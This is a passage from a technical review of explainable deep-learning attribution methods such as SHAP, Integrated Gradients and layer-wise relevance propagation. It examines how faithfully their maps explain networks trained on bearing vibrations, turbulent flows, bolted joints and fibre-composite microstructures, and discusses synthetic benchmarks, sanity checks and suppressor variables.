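Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CS-SHAP*, repeated the envelope attributions on new data, but not the comparison between alignment and performance in new conditions. They first simulated recordings in which each class had its own train of impacts. Fault 1 produced 100 impacts per second that rang at 2.5 kilohertz, and fault 2 produced 125 per second that rang at 3.5 kilohertz. All classes shared a third train and had noise as strong as the signal. A convolutional network classified 99.98 per cent of the test recordings correctly. SHAP scores on time steps gave no useful insight. Envelope scores identified the correct impact rates and attributed nothing to the shared train, but couldn't show whether the ringing frequency mattered.

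For real bearings from Case Western Reserve University, maps of ordinary frequencies attributed the network's recognition of healthy bearings mainly to a steady tone at 360 hertz. The envelope map showed nothing significant because a steady tone has a flat envelope. For an outer-ring fault, two groups of vibrations had the same impact rate but rang at 2.87 and 3.4 kilohertz. The envelope map attributed the network's recognition of the fault to that rate without separating the two groups.

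The proposed remedy, CS-SHAP, scores combinations of ringing frequency and impact rate. It splits the signal's energy into frequency bands, then takes a spectrum of how the energy in each band varies over time. Its maps of the simulated data matched the frequencies and rates used to generate the signals. However, each simulated fault had both a distinctive rate and a distinctive ringing frequency, and a network could reach full accuracy using either one. A map that correctly shows how the classes differ may therefore still be wrong about which differences the network uses.

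The companion study by Decker and colleagues measures a network's sensitivity to impacts at the fault frequency instead of scoring its inputs. The researchers simulated 200 vibrations with impacts at the fault frequency and 200 with impacts at random frequencies, passed them through a trained network, and fitted a linear classifier to separate the two groups by the activity in the network's last hidden layer. The classifier defines a direction that represents impacts at the fault frequency. They then measured how often a step in that direction would raise the network's score for the fault. This calculation is meaningful only if a linear classifier can separate the groups, which users can check before trusting the result, unlike the assumptions of most attribution methods. Of five architectures, only ResNet and DenseNet met this condition consistently.

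### Scoring regions of a turbulent flow

Turbulence has no equivalent of the BPFO, but researchers have long described it in terms of coherent structures, which are regions of organised motion. Cremades, Hoyas and colleagues (2023) used these structures as the features for SHAP in *Identifying regions of importance in wall-bounded turbulence through explainable deep learning*. They simulated flow between two parallel walls and trained a U-net, a convolutional network that shrinks a field to extract large patterns and then expands it again. It predicted the velocity field a short time ahead with an error of about 2 per cent.

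The features were regions where fast or slow fluid moves strongly towards or away from a wall:

$$|uv| > 1.75\,u'v'$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are the departures from the mean velocity along the flow and away from the wall, and $u'$ and $v'$ are the typical sizes of those departures. A field contained about 150 such regions. Kernel SHAP replaced different combinations of them with the mean flow and measured how the prediction error changed. A high score therefore means that the forecast depends heavily on a region, but it doesn't show which way the region pushes the flow.

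Ejections, in which slow fluid moves away from the wall, received 75 per cent of the total credit. Sweeps, in which fast fluid moves towards the wall, received 22 per cent. Dividing each score by the region's volume changed the shares to 42 per cent for ejections and 44 per cent for sweeps. Large regions had high scores and carried much of the turbulent momentum transport, but this correlation essentially disappeared per unit of volume. The researchers repeated the analysis with two replacements that weakened the regions to just below the threshold instead of erasing them, and the main conclusions held.

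The percentages divide credit among the chosen regions only. Fluid outside the threshold was present in every combination, so it couldn't receive credit. If removing the regions raised the error by 1 unit and removing the fluid between them would have raised it by 9, ejections and sweeps would still have shared 97 per cent of the reported total.

To see what the threshold had excluded, Cremades and colleagues also scored every point in two-dimensional measurements from a water tank and drew new regions around the high-scoring points. These regions overlapped with the conventional ones by only about 70 per cent. Cremades, Hoyas and Vinuesa (2024) extended the approach to three-dimensional simulations in *Classically studied coherent structures only paint a partial picture of wall-bounded turbulence*.

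Reverte-Badillo, Cremades and colleagues (2026), in *What explainable deep learning reveals about wall-bounded turbulence*, compared the additional regions with conditional surprisal, a measure of how unlikely a change in velocity is, given the starting velocity. They calculated surprisal from the simulations, without the network. Near the wall, they compared fluid of similar energy at similar distances from the wall. Outside the conventional structures, points with high surprisal were about 11 times as likely as points with low surprisal to belong to a SHAP region at one flow condition, and about 5 times as likely at a more turbulent one. Inside the conventional structures, the ratio was only about 1.3.

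Matching for energy matters because, by construction, the scores tend to be higher in energetic fluid. Reverte-Badillo and colleagues note that the algorithm reduces to Integrated Gradients when it uses a single fixed reference. Every score then contains the local departure from the mean velocity as a factor. At the boundaries between fast and slow fluid inside SHAP regions, much of the apparent excess of surprisal disappeared after they matched for energy. The remaining association gives the extra regions a physical description that doesn't depend on the network. It doesn't establish that these regions drive the flow, as the researchers also caution. Establishing that would require disturbing the regions in a simulation and following the consequences.

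A study of a turbulent jet shows more directly how the choice of regions affects the answer. Amico, Matteucci and Cafiero (2025), in *Data-driven insights into jet turbulence*, trained a U-net on 8,451 measured velocity fields. They defined regions by vorticity, a measure of local rotation, and set the threshold at the value that produced the most separate regions. Raw SHAP scores grew with area because removing a larger region destroys more of the input, so they divided the scores by area. The highest scores then belonged to regions with moderate vorticity and strong dissipation, where turbulent motion turns into heat.

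Amico and colleagues also applied Gradient-SHAP and Grad-CAM, which need no regions in advance, and drew regions around the high scores afterwards. The average structures from these two methods resembled each other but differed from those of ordinary SHAP. They explain that ordinary SHAP could only return vortices because it was given no other regions to score, and warn that this could hide the mechanism. Some of the disagreement may also come from the reference, since ordinary SHAP replaced missing regions with zeros while Gradient-SHAP used the mean flow. Drawing regions afterwards also needs a threshold, which they again chose to maximise the number of regions.

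### Choosing one sensor path out of twelve

*Loose bolt localization and torque prediction in a bolted joint* (Hu, Yue and Groves, 2024) uses region scores in a practical case. The test piece was a pair of aluminium plates held together by 16 bolts, with four transducers that sent ultrasonic waves to one another through the plates. The 12 sender-to-receiver paths had 1,500 measurements each, or 18,000 inputs in total. A one-dimensional convolutional network learned to tell which bolt was loose, if any, and was right in 98.24 per cent of tests.

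The researchers then added up the scores along each path to find the most important one. They used six attribution methods, none of them SHAP or Integrated Gradients, and got four different paths. To choose among the methods, they scrambled up to 100 of the measurements each method ranked highest and recorded how far the network's accuracy fell. Accuracy fell to 26.58 per cent for smooth simple Taylor, which multiplies gradients by changes in the input and averages over noisy copies, but stayed above 75 per cent for the other five.

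Finally, they trained new networks to predict the position of the loose bolt from a single path:

| Input to the new network | Chosen by | Average error (mm) | Training time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transducer 1 to 4 | Smooth simple Taylor | 5.81 | 20 |
| All 12 paths | – | 6.19 | 200 |
| Transducer 4 to 2 | Sensitivity analysis | 8.57 | 20 |
| Transducer 2 to 4 | Deep Taylor, Grad-CAM | 13.03 | 20 |
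| One path | Random choice | 13.51 | 50 |
| Transducer 2 to 3 | Two variants of Grad-CAM | 15.31 | 40 |
| 1,500 compressed values | Autoencoder (a network that compresses data) | 59.22 | 500 |

The best single path did as well as all twelve and needed a tenth of the training time. In a second experiment, which also varied the tightness of two of the bolts, three of the methods selected the path from transducer 4 to 1, the same route in the opposite direction. That path alone gave an error of 5.95 millimetres, compared with 6.64 for all the paths together. The agreement between the two experiments suggests that the route is informative.

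The support for attribution in general is weaker. A randomly chosen path gave a smaller position error than the paths chosen by two of the six methods in the first experiment and by three in the second. The paths from 2 to 4 and from 4 to 2 cross the same piece of plate, yet their errors differ by more than 4 millimetres, so a gap of 0.4 millimetres between the best path and the full input means little. The full-input network also had about 40 times as many weights, which may have put it at a disadvantage with only 1,700 training examples.

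Retraining on the chosen path tests whether that path contains enough information for a new network to do a related task. It doesn't test whether the original network relied on that path, since several paths may carry the same information. The scrambling test addresses that question more directly because it leaves the original network unchanged. Hu and colleagues could also have trained a separate network on each of the twelve candidate paths, in about four minutes at 20 seconds each, to check whether the path chosen from the attributions was the best.

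## A composites study and what its maps support

Raaghav and colleagues used pixel maps to check networks that predict the stiffness and strength of fibre composites. Unlike a vortex or a fault frequency, a pixel has no physical meaning until someone interprets the map, which they did by eye. They concluded that the maps let engineers verify that the networks represent the science of composites. According to the review *From prediction to understanding* (2026), SHAP has become the gold standard for explanations in materials science, but how to evaluate and trust explanations is still an open question. Raaghav and colleagues describe their simulations in enough detail for a reader to check each of their inferences against the simulations.

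### The simulations and the networks

The researchers first used a program to generate artificial cross-sections, scattering circular fibres at random in squares 25.8 micrometres wide. The fibres had a mean radius of 0.516 micrometres, and their volume fraction ran from 20 to 44 per cent in steps of 2 percentage points. Every square held at least 100 fibres, enough to represent the material statistically. Some earlier training sets had fewer than 15 fibres per image and only about 1,000 images.

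A finite-element simulation then stretched each cross-section sideways. It held the left edge in place, pulled the right edge outwards and stopped the bottom edge from moving up or down. The fibres were purely elastic, with a Young's modulus of 15.51 GPa. The epoxy matrix had a modulus of 2.82 GPa (the value for pure matrix in the two-pixel example) and could deform permanently. Each run produced a stress-strain curve, whose initial slope is the composite's Young's modulus. The yield strength is the stress at which the curve crosses a line with that same slope that starts at 0.2 per cent strain.

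The 7,893 successful simulations took about two minutes each, or 263 hours altogether. The researchers trained one convolutional network per property on 85 per cent of the data and tested it on 10 per cent. They also trained ResNet-34, a standard image network, on a sample of the data for comparison. The R² scores were:

| Data | Network | Young's modulus | Yield strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent sample | ResNet-34 | −1.22 | −3.32 |
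| 10 per cent sample | Custom network | 0.958 | 0.932 |
| All 7,893 structures | Custom network | 0.985 | 0.942 |

A negative R² means that ResNet-34 did worse than a model that always predicts the mean. The researchers think it would have done much better with more training, so its failure is only weak evidence for the custom design. The second row is more informative because it shows that the custom network came close to its final scores with fewer than 800 structures. The researchers also call the task relatively simple.

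### What the researchers read in the maps

The paper shows maps for two predictions, one of Young's modulus from an image with 22 per cent fibre and one of yield strength from an image with 40 per cent fibre. In both cases, SHAP and Integrated Gradients place positive credit around the fibres. Integrated Gradients highlights only the fibre boundaries. The SHAP map for Young's modulus also has credit scattered inside the fibres, and the one for yield strength has credit concentrated in the top-right quadrant of many fibres.

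Raaghav and colleagues take the credit around the fibres as a sign that the interface, where fibre and matrix are bonded, plays a pivotal role. They suggest more cautiously that the credit inside the fibres may reflect the load the fibres carry, and that the top-right pattern could mark parts of the interface that raise the yield strength, or zones that yield late. They ask for further validation of their interpretation of the top-right pattern. In the abstract, they state more firmly that the explanations show the networks using the critical geometrical features.

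The researchers also list among their contributions a demonstration that the attributions correlate with the finite-element modelling, but the comparison is visual. They don't show a map beside the simulated stresses or calculate how far the two overlap. The two images are also difficult to compare, because they differ in volume fraction, the property predicted and the network that made the prediction. Any of these differences could explain why the attribution extends into the fibres in one SHAP map and is concentrated in one quadrant in the other.

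### Credit around the fibres

Raaghav and colleagues are right that a strong bond between fibre and matrix improves a composite, but their networks could not have learned this from the training data. The simulations contained only fibre and epoxy, with no separate interface whose strength could vary, so the bond was the same in every training example. The researchers name explicit modelling of the interface as future work.

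Efthymiou, Pradeep and colleagues, in *From microstructural images to properties*, drew the opposite conclusion from a very similar task. Their convolutional network had a single layer of 32 filters, so they could see what each one detected in simulated cross-sections. One filter picked out the inside of the fibres, another the matrix and a third the complete fibre outlines. The rest responded to different parts of the outlines. They then used layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a prediction backwards through the layers in proportion to what each unit contributed. At 10 per cent fibre, it attributed 57 per cent of the modulus prediction to the matrix filter and 29 per cent to the fibre filter. For yield strength, the shares were 83 and 14 per cent.

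Efthymiou and colleagues call this an AI-based rule of mixtures, after the engineering rule that estimates a composite's properties from the proportions of its ingredients. They had expected the outlines to matter little, because the interface had no physical role in their simulations beyond its geometry. Their percentages come from a different attribution method and network, so they can't show that the maps of Raaghav and colleagues are wrong. At 10 per cent fibre, the matrix filter is also active over most of the image, so its share of the attribution can come from more pixels. The point about the interface follows from what the simulations included, not from any map, and it applies equally to both studies.

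The simulations do allow a weaker reading of the maps, that credit around the fibres reflects local stress. Even when the bond never varies, stress concentrates near the fibre boundary, where load passes between a soft and a stiff material. *Tensile Performance Mechanism for Bamboo Fiber-Reinforced, Palm Oil-Based Resin Bio-Composites*, a finite-element study of bamboo fibres in resin, reports large stresses in the zone between the two. But the maps are equally compatible with a network or a method that responds to sharp edges, because fibre boundaries are the only edges in a two-phase image, and salience alone can produce edge-like maps.

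Raaghav and colleagues offer something close to the second explanation. They suggest that the outlines appear in the Integrated Gradients maps because the method may be particularly sensitive to local changes in pixel intensity, such as those at the interface. If so, the outlines reflect how the image looks and would appear whether or not the interface mattered mechanically.

The shape of the credit could help separate the two explanations. When a soft sheet containing one stiff round fibre is stretched sideways, the stress in the matrix beside the fibre is highest at its left and right ends and lower above and below it. Neighbouring fibres distort this pattern, but over many fibres a map that followed stress should favour those ends, while a map that followed edges should trace the whole outline. However, the simulations may be too coarse for the finer detail, because their elements were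 about one fibre radius across on average, or roughly 50 along each side of the square. The researchers report that this mesh was fine enough for the overall properties to converge, but it captures the stress around a single fibre only roughly.

### How much fibre area alone could explain

In the simulations, both properties rise almost linearly with fibre volume fraction. Raaghav and colleagues note that researchers widely regard volume fraction as the main influence on Young's modulus, and they say that fibre arrangement does not significantly affect it. A network that did little more than measure fibre area could therefore score well.

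Other studies support the same conclusion. *A review on machine learning implementation* describes a network by Ding and colleagues that predicted the modulus and strength of similar composites without images, from fibre volume fraction and fibre radius alone, with R² scores of 0.963 and 0.967. Li, Li and colleagues, in *ConvFeatNet ensemble* (2025), simulated 10,000 porous structures and found that Young's modulus fell almost linearly as porosity rose. Strength and fracture energy varied considerably between structures of similar porosity, which suggests that they also depend on the position of the pores. Even for fracture energy, a network given 11 geometric measurements was more accurate than a convolutional network when both had 1,000 examples, with average errors of 1.08 and 1.38 joules per square metre. With 10,000 examples, the convolutional network was more accurate.

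For Young's modulus, measuring fibre area would be sound physics as long as the two materials stay the same. It just wouldn't involve the interface. Yield strength is the harder case, because the researchers think it also depends on local arrangement and on the distances between fibres. To find out whether the network had learned any of that, an engineer would compare it with a rule that knows only the volume fraction. Suppose that rule explains a share $s$ of the variation in yield strength. The share of the remaining variation that the network explains is then

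$$R^2_{\text{rest}} = 1 - \frac{1 - R^2}{1 - s}$$

The network's R² of 0.942 could mean that it learned a good deal about arrangement or almost nothing, depending on how much of the variation volume fraction alone explains. If volume fraction explained 90 per cent, the network would have explained about 42 per cent of the rest. If volume fraction explained 94 per cent, that share would fall to about 3 per cent.

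Raaghav and colleagues could make this comparison from their own plots of each property against volume fraction, which include the correlation. Its square is the R² of a straight-line fit. They instead compare their networks with ResNet-34 and with the published R² scores of an earlier model, 0.964 for modulus and 0.874 for yield strength. Pathan, Ponnusami and colleagues (2019) presented that model in *Predictions of the mechanical properties of unidirectional fibre composites*. They used different structures, with 10 to 60 per cent fibre and three fibre radii, so the scores are not directly comparable.

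The maps outline the fibres, but the network could still be measuring area, because area can be calculated from edges. If the network simply added up fibre pixels, Integrated Gradients with a black reference would fill each fibre evenly instead of outlining it. However, a circle of radius $r$ has a boundary of $2\pi r$ and an area of $\pi r^2$, so its area is the length of its boundary times $r/2$. When all the fibres are the same size, total boundary length gives total area exactly.

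The fibres in this dataset are nearly the same size, because the researchers specify a distribution in which the radii vary by only about 3 per cent. When the fibre fraction rises from 22 to 40 per cent, the total boundary length in one square grows from roughly 570 to 1,030 micrometres, so length and area both increase by a factor of about 1.8. A network could therefore estimate volume fraction from outlines alone, and a faithful map of it would look much like the published ones. Such a network would make errors on thicker fibres, which have less boundary for the same area, so testing it on resized microstructures would reveal its reliance on outlines.

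*Predicting Mechanical Properties of Lignin-Containing Polyurethane Rigid Foams from Microstructure* draws even broader conclusions from similar maps, inferring that its network has learned pore connectivity, anisotropy (a difference in structure between directions) and the aspect ratio of the foam's cells. Connectivity and anisotropy are properties of the whole structure, and a coloured region in a Grad-CAM map cannot show that a network has measured either of them.

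### The top-right quadrant

The concentration of credit in the top-right of the fibres is the most specific pattern in the paper, and it is hard to explain mechanically. If a cross-section is mirrored left to right, the simulation pulls on the original left side and holds the original right. This is the same test apart from a shift of the whole sample, so the modulus and yield strength don't change. The fibre positions are random, so neither side has an advantage on average. Pathan and colleagues use similar reasoning when they expect nearly equal properties in two perpendicular directions.

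A single fibre can still have more neighbours on one side than on the other. But a square with 40 per cent fibre holds about 300 fibres, so chance alone is unlikely to produce a bias towards the same quadrant across the whole image. The simulation restrains the bottom edge and leaves the top free, so turning the cross-section upside down is not an exact symmetry. That might create a difference between top and bottom near those edges, but it would not create a bias towards the right.

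The pattern therefore probably comes from the network, the attribution method or the preparation of the images. This conclusion rests on an argument from symmetry, and no published experiment has confirmed it for these networks. Raaghav and colleagues offer their mechanical explanation as a hypothesis and say that testing it would require developing both the simulations and their framework further. A simpler first test would be to use mirrored microstructures.

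A network can rely on one side of each fibre without losing accuracy. Suppose fibre pixels are coded as 1 and matrix pixels as 0, and a filter has weights +1 and −1 side by side. After the usual step that sets negative responses to zero, the filter responds only at the right-hand edges of fibres. Each time a row of pixels crosses a fibre, it meets one left-hand and one right-hand edge (unless the image border cuts the fibre), so counting right-hand edges works as well as counting both. With a black reference, Integrated Gradients would credit only the last fibre pixel before each right-hand edge. A diagonal version of the filter would put the credit in one quadrant.

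The partial outlines found by Efthymiou and colleagues show that training does produce filters of this kind. A map with credit on one side of every fibre could therefore be entirely faithful to the network and still contain no information about where a composite yields.

### Agreement between two methods

Raaghav and colleagues base their conclusions partly on the agreement between SHAP and Integrated Gradients. This agreement makes a programming error in either map less likely. But both methods explained the same networks, so if a network relied on edges, both maps could agree because they both showed edges.

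The paper doesn't name its SHAP estimator, and how far the two methods check each other depends on that choice. The maps are finely detailed, and the researchers mention superpixels only as a future possibility, so they probably used an estimator that scores single pixels, such as Deep SHAP or GradientSHAP. GradientSHAP would not be an independent check on Integrated Gradients, and even Deep SHAP gave almost the same maps as Integrated Gradients in the climate example of Mamalakis and colleagues.

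The paper doesn't specify the reference inputs either. It mentions a predefined baseline image for Integrated Gradients but doesn't describe it. Anyone trying to reproduce the maps would have to look for these settings in the released code, which the paper describes as code for reproducing the dataset.

It is unclear what the empty fibre interiors in the Integrated Gradients maps mean without knowing the reference image. If fibres are white and the reference is black, the interiors could have received credit, so their emptiness shows that the network's average sensitivity to those pixels was close to zero. If the reference is white, or a blurred copy of the image, the interiors could not have received credit whatever the network did. SHAP does credit some interiors, which Raaghav and colleagues attribute to fundamental differences between the methods, but using a different reference for each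 method could produce the same contrast.

*Transferable 3D Convolutional Neural Networks for Elastic Constants Prediction in Nanoporous Metals* says more about the reference it compares inputs against, but the details are hard to reconcile. It mentions Deep SHAP as an example of the available approximations and treats removing a region as replacing it with void. It also reports negative scores where voids weaken the metal. If those scores lie on the voids themselves, the reference must have contained some metal at those points, because a void compared with a void scores zero. A high score elsewhere would then not measure the effect of replacing metal with void alone.

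### The structures that never reached the network

The researchers generated 13,000 cross-sections and used 7,893. They disclose in a footnote that they excluded the other 39 per cent mostly because the finite-element program could not divide the narrow gaps between closely spaced fibres into elements, though some simulations also failed because of disruptions on the computing system. Efthymiou and colleagues kept 1,485 of their 1,800 structures after some simulations did not produce all five properties they needed.

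The exclusions matter most for yield strength. Raaghav and colleagues list the distances between fibres among the factors that may control yielding, and the meshing failures removed many of the structures with the smallest distances. The test set went through the same filter, so the R² of 0.942 describes accuracy on structures that the program could mesh. Accuracy on the full set might be lower. If most failures occurred at high volume fractions, where fibres lie closer together, the remaining structures would be unusually well spaced, and their strength might follow volume fraction more closely than in the full set.

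Attribution maps cannot reveal this gap. A map of a retained structure shows how the network responds to that structure, and a map of a discarded one would show how the network extrapolates but not whether its prediction was right. The maps also do not cover the densest composites, because the generating program could not pack fibres beyond 44 per cent, while real composites reach about 60 per cent. Efthymiou and colleagues tried their network on microscope images of a real carbon-fibre composite that averaged 58.7 per cent fibre.

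The researchers could still measure the size of this gap without running another simulation, because the program that generated the cross-sections recorded the centre and radius of every fibre. They could use those records to compare the fibre spacing in the 5,107 discarded structures with the spacing in the rest. Remeshing a few hundred of the discarded structures with smaller elements would then show how inaccurate the network's predictions are when fibres nearly touch.

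## Experiments in which the right answer is known

Raaghav and colleagues could judge their attribution maps only by what they already knew about composites. A proper check requires a task in which the contribution of each part of the input to the answer is known beforehand, and real engineering data seldom provide one. A finite-element simulation gives the stress at every point of a specimen, but it does not show which pixels a network used to predict the stiffness, and many different rules can lead to the same prediction.

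Removing the highlighted inputs and measuring how far accuracy falls, much as Hu and colleagues did with their bolted plates, can rank several methods, but all of them may have missed the inputs that matter most. Researchers therefore use synthetic tasks, in which they write the rule that produces the answers. They train a network until it reproduces the rule almost perfectly, then compare the network's attribution maps with the contributions that the rule implies.

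### A sum of known contributions

Mamalakis and colleagues built such a task for regression from a function that is a sum of separate terms:

$$F(x) = C_1(x_1) + C_2(x_2) + \dots + C_d(x_d)$$

Each term depends on only one input and is zero when that input is zero, so the contribution of input $i$ relative to a reference of zeros is $C_i(x_i)$, even when the term is nonlinear. For example, $F = 2x_1 + x_2^2$ equals 11 at the point (1, 3), with contributions of 2 and 9. Integrated Gradients recovers the 9 exactly because the slope in $x_2$ rises from 0 to 6 along the path, averaging 3, while $x_2$ increases by 3. Shapley values also give 9, because changing $x_2$ from 0 to 3 adds 9 regardless of the order in which the inputs are changed.

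The inputs were a million artificial maps of sea temperature at 458 points, with the same spatial correlations as real observations. Each point's term was a piecewise linear function of its temperature, with five break points, and neighbouring points had similar functions. A fully connected network trained on 900,000 of the maps reached an R² slightly above 0.99 on the other 100,000, while a linear model reached 0.65. The correlation between the attribution maps and the true contributions averaged about 0.8 for Integrated Gradients and about 0 for plain gradients, which confirms on a large scale that sensitivity and attribution are different quantities. The study did not test any SHAP method.

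The 0.8 must fall short of perfect agreement mostly because the network had learned a slightly different function, since Integrated Gradients with a reference of zeros makes only numerical errors on a sum of separate terms. Neighbouring sea temperatures rise and fall together, so a network can shift some weight from one point to the next with hardly any loss of accuracy. A map can therefore be entirely faithful to a network with an R² of 0.99 and still be noticeably wrong about the physical system.

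The benchmark is also easy because its inputs never interact, so SHAP and Integrated Gradients cannot differ in how they divide an interaction's effect among the inputs.

### Circles and squares

Mamalakis and colleagues designed a task in which a convolutional network decides whether circular or square frames cover more pixels in an image. Each 65-by-65-pixel image contains non-overlapping frames of random number, size and position. Frame pixels have the value 1 and all others 0. After training on 450,000 images, the network was right on just over 99 per cent of 50,000 test images. Compared with a blank image, every pixel of a square frame counts towards the answer "squares", and every pixel of a circular frame counts equally against it.

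These are the approximate correlations with the correct map in the images that the researchers show:

| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, composite rule | 0.8–0.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5–0.6 |
| Deep SHAP | 0.5–0.6 |
| PatternAttribution | 0.4 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, positive contributions only | 0.1–0.2 |

The composite rule uses both positive and negative contributions in the final, fully connected layers and only positive ones in the convolutional layers. It also scored highest when the researchers compared the methods over many more images.

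Integrated Gradients and Deep SHAP mostly gave the frames the right sign, but their maps were speckled. Mamalakis and colleagues put this partly down to gradient shattering, the loss of correlation between gradients at neighbouring inputs in deep networks. The noise was much worse in a network almost twice as deep, which counted atmospheric rivers (long, narrow bands of moist air) in simulated weather maps. Its Integrated Gradients maps were too noisy to interpret, whereas Deep SHAP and the composite rule highlighted winds near the rivers. That task has no known correct map, and the network was right only 62 per cent of the time, so although the clearer maps were more plausible, they were not necessarily more faithful to the network.

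The positive-only rule lost the signs altogether and gave circles and squares the same colour. PatternAttribution, which tries to separate the useful signal in an input from distracting variation, had a similar problem. One of the images contains 270 square pixels and 180 circle pixels. A copy of that image, used as the map, would have a correlation of 0.19 with the correct map, about as good as the positive-only rule. Integrated Gradients and Deep SHAP did far better than a copy. Circle and square pixels are equally bright, so these two methods can only have got the signs from the network, which is evidence that their maps contain information about what a network has learned.

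Then the researchers subtracted 1 from every pixel, so that frames became 0 and the background −1, and adjusted the network to keep its predictions the same. The Deep SHAP map hardly changed. The Integrated Gradients map, still computed with a reference of zeros, now showed only the outlines of the frames, because inputs equal to the reference get a score of zero. Moving the reference to −1 too would have restored the original map. The change of coding alone had produced outlines with empty interiors, like those in the fibre maps of Raaghav and colleagues.

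The composite rule's lead is harder to interpret. The correct map gives equal credit to every pixel of a frame, but a network can get 99 per cent of the answers right without weighting every pixel equally. It might rely more on corners and edges. If it did, the speckled maps could represent the network more faithfully than the smooth map, even though the smooth map is closer to the correct one. Mamalakis and colleagues used a huge training set to keep the difference between the correct map and the network's actual reasoning small, but they accept that some difference always remains. They found no method that was best for every purpose and recommend comparing several.

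### Maps from randomised networks

Some tests need no correct map because they only check whether a map changes when the network does. The best-known is from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues. They replaced the weights of a trained network with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recomputed the map each time. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM gave different maps as more layers were randomized. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values during the backward pass, gave the same map however many layers they randomized. A second check used networks trained on randomly shuffled labels. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods fully passed both checks, although numerical measures sometimes detected a difference between maps that looked alike.

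Multiplying the gradient by the input can make a map misleading. In an example from the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the gradient times the input shows the outline of a bird throughout the randomisation. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) reports the shape of a handwritten 3 in the map of a network fitted to randomised data. The gradients of such a network may be little more than noise, but multiplying them by the image gives zero wherever the image is zero, so the shape remains visible.

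Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP multiply by the difference from the reference in much the same way. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) computed both methods and Deep SHAP without this factor and found that the maps did respond to random weights. Without the factor, however, the scores no longer add up to the change in the prediction.

Passing the check is only a minimum requirement, because a method that turned the weights into meaningless noise would also pass. A failure is also hard to interpret. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) cites a reply by Yona and Greenfeld, who showed that the outcome depends on the distribution of the data and concluded that it shouldn't be the only basis for comparing methods. If every image shows one object on a black background and the reference is black, even a perfectly faithful map of a random network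 will show the object's shape.

### Looking for a shortcut nobody has named

In practice, an engineer usually wants to know whether a map would reveal a shortcut that nobody suspects. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted shortcuts in three sets of images: hand X-rays for estimating bone age, knee X-rays for assessing arthritis, and photographs of dog breeds. The shortcut was a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and it always appeared with the same class.

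To verify that a network relied on the shortcut, the researchers added it to images of other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the shortcut's class. They treated a network as dependent if this happened more than 85 per cent of the time, and as normal if it happened less than 10 per cent of the time for every shortcut and class. Then they compared the maps with a mask of the tag, using an index of visual similarity that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. Integrated Gradients scored as follows on images that contained the tag:

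| Task | Network that relied on the tag | Normal network |
|---|---|---|
| Bone age | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Knee arthritis | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Dog breeds | 0.79 | 0.77 |

In the dog task, the maps matched the tag almost equally well whether or not the network relied on it. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted would have wrongly concluded that the normal network relied on it. The researchers had already verified that the tag rarely changed the normal network's decision, so these maps are hard to defend as faithful, although the tag may have shifted the class scores slightly without changing the top class. The two networks were easier to tell apart on the bone-age images. None of the methods worked reliably for the blurred background. The study did not test any SHAP method.

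Adebayo and colleagues also showed predictions and explanations to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, and asked whether they would recommend the network for use. No group conclusively rejected the faulty networks without a warning about possible shortcuts. Among people who were warned, only those using a concept method did so. A concept method tests the network for a feature that the user names, much as Decker and colleagues tested theirs for impacts at the fault frequency. This part of the study used SmoothGrad as its attribution method, so the result doesn't directly cover Integrated Gradients. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that maps can confirm a visible shortcut if the user already suspects it and examines images that contain it.

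*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It proposes a different way to score explanations, with all types on a common scale, and argues that some may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. Both studies evaluate explanations by comparing networks with and without the shortcut, which is difficult in practice because an engineer usually has a single network and no shortcut-free copy to compare it with.

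### A sensor that says nothing about the load

A method can be right to credit an input that is unrelated to the quantity being predicted, because the model may use that input to correct another. Suppose a machine carries a load of 10 kilonewtons (kN) and has two sensors. The first reads 13 kN, which is the load plus an error from temperature drift. The second does not respond to the load and reads only the drift, 3 kN. The best model subtracts the second reading from the first and gets exactly 10 kN. With a reference of zero for both sensors, Integrated Gradients and baseline Shapley values credit 13 kN to the first sensor and −3 kN to the second, although the second sensor alone gives no information about the load.

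The second sensor is a suppressor, a feature that carries no information on the target but helps a model to remove noise from another feature. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out the general case for a classifier with two inputs. Only the first input contains the signal. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the typical sizes of the noise in the two inputs and $c$ is the correlation between them, the weights of the best linear model satisfy

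$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

The suppressor gets a weight of zero only if the noise in the two inputs is uncorrelated. Otherwise, Integrated Gradients gives it a nonzero attribution whenever its value differs from the reference, and Wilming and colleagues proved that marginal and conditional Shapley values credit it too. Looking only at the largest weights doesn't help, because the uninformative sensor can have the largest weight. If the drift sensor were a third as sensitive, it would read 1 kN, and the model would have to multiply its reading by −3, giving it three times the weight of the informative sensor.

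A suppressor differs from a shortcut in that it doesn't predict the target even in the training data. The drift sensor also makes the model more dependable in new conditions. On a hotter day with a drift of 8 kN, the sensors read 18 and 8 kN, and the model still returns 10 kN. An engineer who removed the drift sensor because it looked suspicious on a map would introduce an error of 3 kN on the first day and 8 kN on the hotter day.

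The same sensor could also become a shortcut. If the engineers had tested all their heavy loads on hot afternoons, the drift alone would predict the load, and a network that learned to rely on it would fail on a cool morning. An attribution to the drift sensor doesn't show whether the network is using it as a shortcut.

In images, the brightness of the microscope lamp can rise with the stiffness of the specimens or vary at random. If it varies at random, a good network may use the matrix around the fibres to estimate the lighting and correct for it. A faithful map would then assign importance to the matrix, which an engineer might mistake for evidence about mechanics.

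Researchers disagree about whether such credit is an error. Wilming and colleagues adopt a definition under which a feature can be important only if it has a statistical association with the target, so any credit to a suppressor is a false alarm. But the model does subtract the second reading, so a map that left it out would misrepresent how the output depends on the input. The right score is −3 for an engineer who wants to know what the model computes, and zero for one who wants to know what is related to the load.

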